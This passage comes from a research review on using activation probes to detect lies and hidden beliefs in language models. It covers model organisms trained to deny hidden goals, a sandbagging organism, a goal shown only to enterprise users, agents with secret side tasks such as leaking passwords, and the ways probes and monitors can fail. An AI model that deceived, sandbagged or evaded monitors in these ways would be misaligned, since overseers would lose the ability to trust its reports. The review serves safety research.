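### Proving a hidden belief

A model can learn to give a false denial by reflex, so the researchers had to show that their organisms really held the hidden beliefs. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. Many use Llama-3.3-70B, which is also unreliable when it describes itself. When asked about four behaviors it had not been trained to have, the ordinary version of that model reported having them in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

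The deeper problem is circularity, because a researcher can't prove that a model holds a belief it denies without already being able to detect that belief. Suppose a method can find the hidden belief in half of all lying models. If researchers use it to decide which models count as lying, their test will include only that half, and the method will score 100% despite missing the other half.

The researchers kept a response only if the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief, as when a model organism wrote that it knew the user was female but should deny it. The chain-of-thought judge reads the same reasoning, so its balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained model organisms is partly a result of this selection. If a model also kept its belief out of its reasoning, the judge would have no evidence to use.

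The probes benefit less directly, but a belief that a model spells out in words may also be unusually clear in its activations, so the probes' results could be too optimistic as well.

Behavior on new tasks gives some evidence of an organism's beliefs that doesn't depend on direct questions. The gender organisms acted on the assumed gender in 60% of new tasks on one base model and 78% on the other. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. These checks show that an organism holds the belief in general, but the belief might not be active in the particular response a detector has to judge.

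### More training data and larger probes

In a study published in October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on the same organisms. They trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, including deception games, role-play and false reports about tool use. About half the transcripts contain a lie, and a reader can tell which ones from the transcript and well-known facts. The tests included lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone.

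In a direct comparison on seven organisms, their small transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe. Their single-layer linear probes reached 0.74 to 0.86, depending on the layer. Reading several layers and tokens with a more flexible probe therefore explains at least 0.09 of the difference. The training data and everything else that differed between the studies explain at most 0.11.

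The researchers also tested the probes on AI agents with secret side tasks, such as leaking passwords. On one set of environments, the best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987, slightly above the 0.977 of the best text monitor that couldn't see the agent's reasoning. The effect of the training data may come more from its quantity than its variety. Performance on the agent tests kept rising as the training data grew to the full dataset, but with 15,000 training examples, changing the number of sources they came from moved the average AUROC by at most 0.015.

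Detection rates were also low even where AUROCs were high. In a version of the organism test that added the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the transformer probe had a median AUROC of 0.91, but with 2% false alarms it caught a median of only 40% of the lies. On these organisms, the probe had no clear advantage over the model's own probabilities of answering "Yes" or "No" to the added question, which also had a median AUROC of 0.91.

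The probe mostly failed on the organism that underperforms at mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this organism may not believe it has a hidden goal when someone asks. As support, they report that another tool for interpreting activations also did poorly, and that AUROC rose to 0.93 when the organism had just answered a mathematics question. This is the circular problem again, because the explanation treats a failed reading as evidence that there was no belief to read. The mathematics answer also puts an example of the behavior in the transcript, which makes the test more like the probe's training data.

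A model's belief can depend heavily on context. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, only when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. For those users, the probe separated false denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. For free-tier users, the model behaved normally and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials at the same cutoff, so an auditor who tested only that tier would have missed the goal. The free-tier AUROC was still 0.745, although the model had no goal to hide there, so the probe may also respond to which goal a question mentions.

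The study gives some evidence that probes work better on larger models. On questions about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, all the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.98 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion or more parameters, compared with 0.61 to 0.80 on the 2B model. These lies come from training rather than a prompt. But the honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so some of the separation between honest and false answers could reflect their topics. The labels also record whether an answer was false, and a small model might believe its false answers.

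### Directions that change during a conversation

A probe may work at the start of a conversation and give the opposite reading later. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B's activations at the answers to yes-or-no questions about basic facts. The probe's scores reversed after the user said it was "opposite day" and the model gave a few reversed answers. The researchers then added opposite-day examples to the training data, so that the probe had to use a signal the instruction didn't affect.

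The improved probe still scored false answers above true ones on some subjects. After one conversation in which the model talked about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god, the probe did this for answers about chakras but still ranked answers about general science correctly. The model's accuracy changed in the same way, falling from 78% to 0% on the chakra questions but only from 99% to 95% on general ones.

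Probing an earlier layer didn't avoid the reversal, which appeared about a third of the way through the network, as soon as factuality became readable, and persisted in later layers. In the models that answered as Alice or Bob, by contrast, the right answer usually stayed readable in the middle layers. A long conversation may change how the model processes a subject from the start, whereas fine-tuning on Bob's mistakes might mainly change the last steps before the answer.

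Larger models changed more. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and small in the 4B version. If this holds in other model families, a larger model's beliefs could be easier to read on isolated statements but harder to read late in a conversation.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its knowledge hasn't changed. When one transcript had the model argue both sides of whether it is conscious, the readings switched with each speaker. A science-fiction story with similar content had much less effect than a conversation in which the model had apparently made the claims itself. A replayed conversation written by another model had about as much effect as a real one.

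The persona experiments support this interpretation. Von Klinski and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 27B, and their probe's AUROC never fell below 0.90, so ordinary knowledge can stay readable while that model plays a role. But their personas came from a one-line prompt and a single question. Running their probe on the chakra conversation would show whether the knowledge was still there or whether a long conversation changes more than a short prompt does.

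### Whether the reading is a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann object that a probe may have learned something that merely accompanies belief, and their objection is stronger when a model lies. The obvious test is to run the probe on examples where the model's belief differs from what usually accompanies it, but the researcher needs to know what the model believes to label those examples.

One reply is to rule out, one at a time, the properties a probe might be tracking instead of belief, as the opposite-day and obedience tests do. This makes the remaining alternatives less plausible, but no set of tests can cover every property that accompanies belief. Von Klinski and colleagues accept much of the objection and cite the failures of earlier probes as evidence for it.

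Another reply is to define belief without using a probe. Von Klinski and colleagues count something as a model's "default belief" if the ordinary assistant says it consistently across five answers when it has no reason to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence: the conversation clearly establishes the fact, the model states it once the pressure to say otherwise is gone, or the model couldn't have done well in training without learning it. These definitions make experiments possible, but they assume that a belief shown in one context is still present in another. That assumption seems to fail for the Bird Labs model.

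Levinstein and Herrmann also require that the model use what the probe reads. Dingeto tested this by adding the direction for a recognized answer to the activations at a wrong option. Gemma-2-9B then chose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% with random directions. The model therefore uses the direction to some extent, though most of its answers didn't change.

The role-play results also raise the possibility that a model has no single belief about a claim for a probe to find, if it represents the claim as true in one role and false in another. An auditor then has to choose which role to probe. The ordinary assistant is a reasonable choice for most facts, but it is less suitable for hidden goals, because the role in which the model has the goal may be the one the auditor most needs to examine.

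Cooney and colleagues' weak hope is for a tool that is useful as one of several in an audit. This avoids part of the dispute, because such a tool can be useful whether or not it reads a belief. But their strong hope requires a claim such as "this model does not believe it has a hidden goal", so it depends on how one answers Levinstein and Herrmann. On GLM-5.1, one of the most capable models tested, the best single-layer detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91 even on prompted lies, which the researchers consider too low to support such a claim.

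## Predicting how readable future models will be

The truth law for Qwen2.5 predicts a probe error of about 0.033 on plain facts for a model built much like Qwen2.5 with 1 trillion parameters, compared with 0.056 measured on the 72B model. Other reasonable ways of extrapolating the data give errors from 0.006 to 0.052. We can't extrapolate the error for lies that come from training, because Cooney and colleagues' models trained to lie all had 27 billion parameters.

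### Extending the truth law

The lowest error (1 − AUROC) of Wu and Wei's all-layer probe on Qwen2.5 was close to 0.15 N^(−0.22), with N in billions of parameters. For a model with one trillion parameters, this formula gives an error of 0.033, or an AUROC of 0.967. If the scores of true and false statements followed bell curves of equal width, a cutoff with 1% false alarms would catch about 61% of false statements, compared with 47% at the 72B model's error.

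Labels would hardly be a constraint. The label law predicts an error of 0.078 with 1,000 labels and 0.038 with 10,000.

The exponent has a standard error of only 0.02, but that understates the uncertainty. When Wu and Wei tested the size law on the next model in a family, that model was two to three times as large as the largest one in the fit. A 1,000B model is 14 times as large as Qwen2.5-72B. Here are some other ways to make the forecast:

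| Method | Error at 1,000B |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 law as fitted | 0.033 |
| From the 72B measurement, with the flattest slope found in three neighboring Qwen2.5 models | 0.043 |
| The same, with the steepest slope | 0.027 |
| Steady growth in the share of facts that Qwen2.5 models know | 0.019 |
| Ministral-3 line | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5 line, last-token probe | 0.006 |

The curve in the fourth row assumes that all the error comes from facts the model doesn't know, and that each tenfold increase in size adds about 12 percentage points to the share it does know. This curve and the power law are within 0.01 of each other at all seven Qwen2.5 sizes, so the measurements are barely enough to distinguish them. But at 1,000B, one predicts nearly twice as much error as the other.

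The last row is the least reliable. The largest Qwen3.5 model in the fit is 9B, and this row extends the line to more than 100 times that size. A test also couldn't show an error of 0.006 if more than 0.6% of its labels were wrong.

The figure of 0.033 depends on several assumptions:

- The developer trains the new model much as Alibaba trained Qwen2.5. The amount of training matters as well as the size, because Wu and Wei found that probe error also falls as pre-training goes on.
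- The statements are short, plain claims like those in Wikidata. The law says nothing about counting or arithmetic.
- People can supply correct labels.
- Later training doesn't damage the signal. Assistant training helped in Qwen2.5, where the last-token probe's exponent was 0.30 for the assistants and 0.27 for the base models with 100,000 labels. But the finished versions of Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had errors about 0.005 above the line for Qwen3.5 base models.

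### More general concepts and wider activations

Marks and Tegmark suggested that larger models represent more abstract concepts. If so, a single probe should work on more kinds of statements as models grow. So far, probes have transferred better in larger models only between simple factual subjects. The suggestion therefore supports expecting low error on plain facts, which the size law already predicts.

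Wider activations could make beliefs easier to read by reducing the overlap between unrelated properties. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√d, which is 0.033 for Qwen2.5-0.5B (896 dimensions) and 0.011 for the 72B model (8,192 dimensions). A truth probe on the larger model should therefore pick up about a third as much of each unrelated property. But larger models probably represent more properties, and the total interference from n unrelated properties of equal strength is about √(n/d). A model that is nine times as wide gains nothing if it also represents nine times as many properties.

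The best evidence that greater width makes beliefs more readable is Wu and Wei's comparison of equally deep models, but the wider model had also learned more. In the toy model of truth encoding, where the number of facts was fixed, extra width stopped helping beyond a certain point.

### Whether larger models are more linear across layers

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested whether a simple linear system can predict how a change to an activation passes through the remaining layers. They used three sizes of GPT-2 and ten text-classification tasks, such as detecting toxicity or irony:

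1. At each layer, they took the difference-of-means direction for the property at the last token.
2. They added a small push along this direction before one layer and measured how much the property's score changed at the end of the network. Repeating this for every layer gave a curve of sensitivity against depth.
3. They approximated each layer by a 32-by-32 matrix that describes how a small change passes through it.
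4. They multiplied the matrices to predict the curve, then compared it with the curve measured on other prompts.

The average rank correlation between the predicted and measured curves was 0.77 in the smallest model, 0.81 in the middle one and 0.995 in GPT-2-large. Nettasinghe and Joseph conclude that larger models have simpler dynamics within a given context, although they are more complex overall.

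Three models from one old family, all with fewer than a billion parameters, are weak evidence for a law, and nearly all of the increase came in one step. Some of the agreement between the predicted and measured curves may also arise simply because both rise toward the last layer. Any two curves that rise steadily have a rank correlation of 1, and some of the measured curves did rise almost steadily. But the matrices also predicted curves with plateaus and dips, so a shared rise can't explain all of the agreement.

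A bigger problem for the forecast is that a property can behave linearly within each context without being linearly readable across contexts. For example, if a layer computes truth as association times polarity, raising the association by 0.1 raises truth by 0.1 in a plain statement and lowers it by 0.1 in a negated one. Both responses are linear, but a probe has to use the same weights for both statements.

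*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* reports a similar local result for much larger models, up to Llama 3.3 70B. For any one input, a linear system can reproduce the next-token prediction almost exactly, but each input needs its own system. The result doesn't establish a trend with size.

Some of the linearity comes from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues found in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* that the activations of successive layers have an almost perfectly linear relationship, with a similarity score of 0.99. The score dropped when they removed the running total and looked only at what each layer added. When a layer adds little, the activation barely changes, so its relationship to the previous layer's activation is nearly linear.

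### Layers that do similar work

Individual layers seem to do less in deeper models. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns a token's activation in the Pythia models. The first and last layers turned it by close to 90 degrees, while the middle layers each turned it by a similar small angle, roughly inversely proportional to the model's number of layers. Extra layers therefore seem to split the same work into smaller steps instead of adding more abstract stages of processing.

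They attribute this to averaging. If each of ℓ layers approximates the same transformation with independent errors, the combined error shrinks as 1/√ℓ. The model's loss grows with the square of that error, so it shrinks as 1/ℓ. In a fit to about 200 training runs of another model family, the depth-dependent part of the loss fell as ℓ^(−1.2 ± 0.3).

Probe error fell from Qwen2.5-0.5B to the 72B model by about as much as it would if averaging over more layers also reduced noise in the truth signal. The match is probably a coincidence, because error also fell between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same number of layers. Going from the 0.5B model's 24 layers to the 72B model's 80 would reduce the noise by a factor of √(80/24), or 1.8. With normally distributed scores, that would lower a probe error of 0.18 to about 0.05, compared with the measured 0.056.

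The study is more useful for choosing a layer. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge that layers may form groups with different functions, and that a deeper model may mainly have more layers in each group. When they repeated the Space Needle experiment on Pythia-12B, they found an earlier group that retrieved information about the landmark and a later one that extracted the city. If groups grow in proportion, the best relative depth should stay roughly the same as models get deeper. The Qwen2.5 results fit this, since the best layers were between 0.64 and 0.80 of the depth in models with 24 to 80 layers. That range is a sensible place to start on a larger model from the same family.

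### Beliefs that people can't label

Wu and Wei could label a million statements because Wikidata already contained the answers. A future model's most important beliefs may be about things nobody can easily check, such as whether a long program it wrote has a hidden weakness. A probe for those beliefs has to learn from statements that are easier to check and generalize to the harder ones.

In 2021, the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described how this could fail. A method trained on human labels might learn to report what a person would think instead of what the model believes. Suppose a capable model represents both, using 1 for true and −1 for false:

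| Statement | Model's belief | What a person would think | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An easy truth | 1 | 1 | True |
| An easy falsehood | −1 | −1 | False |
| A popular misconception | −1 | 1 | True, by mistake |
| "This program is safe", when it has a subtle flaw | −1 | 1 | None |

Training favors a probe that reads the model's representation of human opinion, because that probe matches all three labels, while one that reads the model's own belief gets the third label wrong. The favored probe then scores the flawed program as safe.

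As models get larger, a probe could become more likely to learn human opinion instead of the model's beliefs. A small model may be unable to predict which mistakes people make, so it has no direction that fits the mistaken labels. A larger model predicts those mistakes better, so it may have one. Removing doubtful labels from the training data would take away the human-opinion probe's advantage, but both probes would then fit equally well, and the labels couldn't be used to tell which one tracks the model's beliefs.

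In Mallen and colleagues' test, probes trained on easy questions carried over to hard ones better in more capable models, which is mildly reassuring. But the largest model tested had only 12 billion parameters, and the researchers knew the answers to the hard questions. A more direct test would train probes on novices' labels and score the probes against experts' labels. If probes on larger models repeat more of the novices' typical mistakes, the worry is justified.

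Training can also directly undermine a probe, because a model rewarded when the probe rates it as honest may learn to get that rating without becoming more honest.

### Long reasoning and many agents

The belief could be represented at any token in a long chain of thought, which is probably why Boppana and colleagues' single-token probe mostly failed on DeepSeek-R1. As chains get longer, researchers have more tokens to search for the belief.

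Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Unwritten reasoning increases the need for probes but doesn't necessarily make them work less well, since the intermediate steps still have to pass through the activations.

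When several agents work together, their combined information may support a conclusion that none of them represents. Suppose one agent's activations encode that a payment went to a company, and another's encode that the company is under sanctions. Neither agent represents the payment as illegal, so probing each one would not find that belief, even if the two together are breaking the law. This argument is from first principles rather than measurement, but it suggests that developers will need to monitor messages between agents as well as activations.

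### When size and depth have no single meaning

For a mixture-of-experts model, N in the size law could be either the total number of parameters or the number used for each token. If a model has 1,000 billion parameters and uses 32 billion for each token, the Qwen2.5 law gives an error of 0.033 using the total and 0.070 using the per-token count.

Qwen3.5 35B-A3B had the same error as an ordinary model with about 13 billion parameters. That size is roughly 60% of the way from its active parameter count to its total count on a log scale. The same rule would give the 1,000B model an effective size of about 260 billion parameters and an error of 0.044. Wu and Wei probed only five mixture-of-experts models, and they leave open which count to use.

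In a looped model, which runs the same layers several times, depth is ambiguous too. If the model runs eight layers ten times, layer 5 on the second pass is 63% of the way through the layers but only 16% of the way through the computation. The parameter count includes each weight only once, however many times it is used. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues note that looping seems to make better use of the layered structure of data. If so, later passes may do different work from earlier ones, and a developer would have to probe the model after every pass.

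Other design changes may matter less. Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model family that combines attention with a different kind of layer called Mamba, also followed the size law in Wu and Wei's tests.

### What developers use now

Google and Anthropic both use probes in production, mainly to detect misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers, explains that checking every query with a second language model about as capable as the first can double the cost of running a service. A probe adds almost no cost because the model has already computed the activations. Combining the two methods can lower the cost and the error rate.

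Wu and Wei's all-layer probe follows the design of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, so the scaling laws describe a kind of probe that developers use. Misuse is an easier target for a probe than belief, because people can usually tell whether a request is harmful.

Anthropic also translates activations into text. According to Lindsey, its interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks completely toward work that can improve safety within about 18 months. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defense. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift toward practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

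*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. One copy of the model generates a description of an activation, and a second copy is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards a close match between the rebuilt activation and the original. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variance.

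During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used the descriptions to find cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't write this down. The descriptions also helped explain why an early version had answered an English message in Russian. Russian appeared repeatedly in the descriptions before the model switched languages, which led the researchers to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated answers.

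This method needs no labels for truth, which helps where people can't supply them. But the training doesn't require the descriptions to be accurate, and they sometimes contain false details, such as a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right and that claims repeated at neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. The method also leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which could include a belief, since a belief may account for a very small part of an activation. For now, the method is better for suggesting what to investigate than for establishing what a model believes.

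### What to measure on each new model

A forecast can help a developer decide how many labels to collect, but it can't replace these measurements:

1. **Forecast error.** Fit the size law to smaller models in the same family and write down the prediction before training a probe. If the measured error is much higher, check the token and the layer before blaming the model.
2. **Error at every layer.** Use the same plain, negated and counting statements as for the previous model. For a looped model, repeat this after each pass.
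3. **Knowledge of the test facts.** Ask about them in open questions, and report probe error separately for the facts that every size knows.
4. **The effect of each training stage.** Run the old probe on the newly trained version, then train a new one. If only the new probe works, the direction has moved. If neither works, the signal may have weakened.
5. **Transfer.** Test subjects, writing styles and languages that were absent from the probe's training data.
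6. **Lies.** Place true and false answers after the same role-play prompt, and include model organisms built from the new model.
7. **Long contexts.** Compare readings of the same facts at the start and end of a long conversation, and at several points in a chain of thought.
8. **Human mistakes.** Train one probe on novices' labels and another on experts' labels, then see where they disagree.
9. **Detection rate.** Set the cutoff on ordinary conversations and report the share of false statements the probe catches with 1% false alarms. Repeat this whenever the model or its typical use changes.
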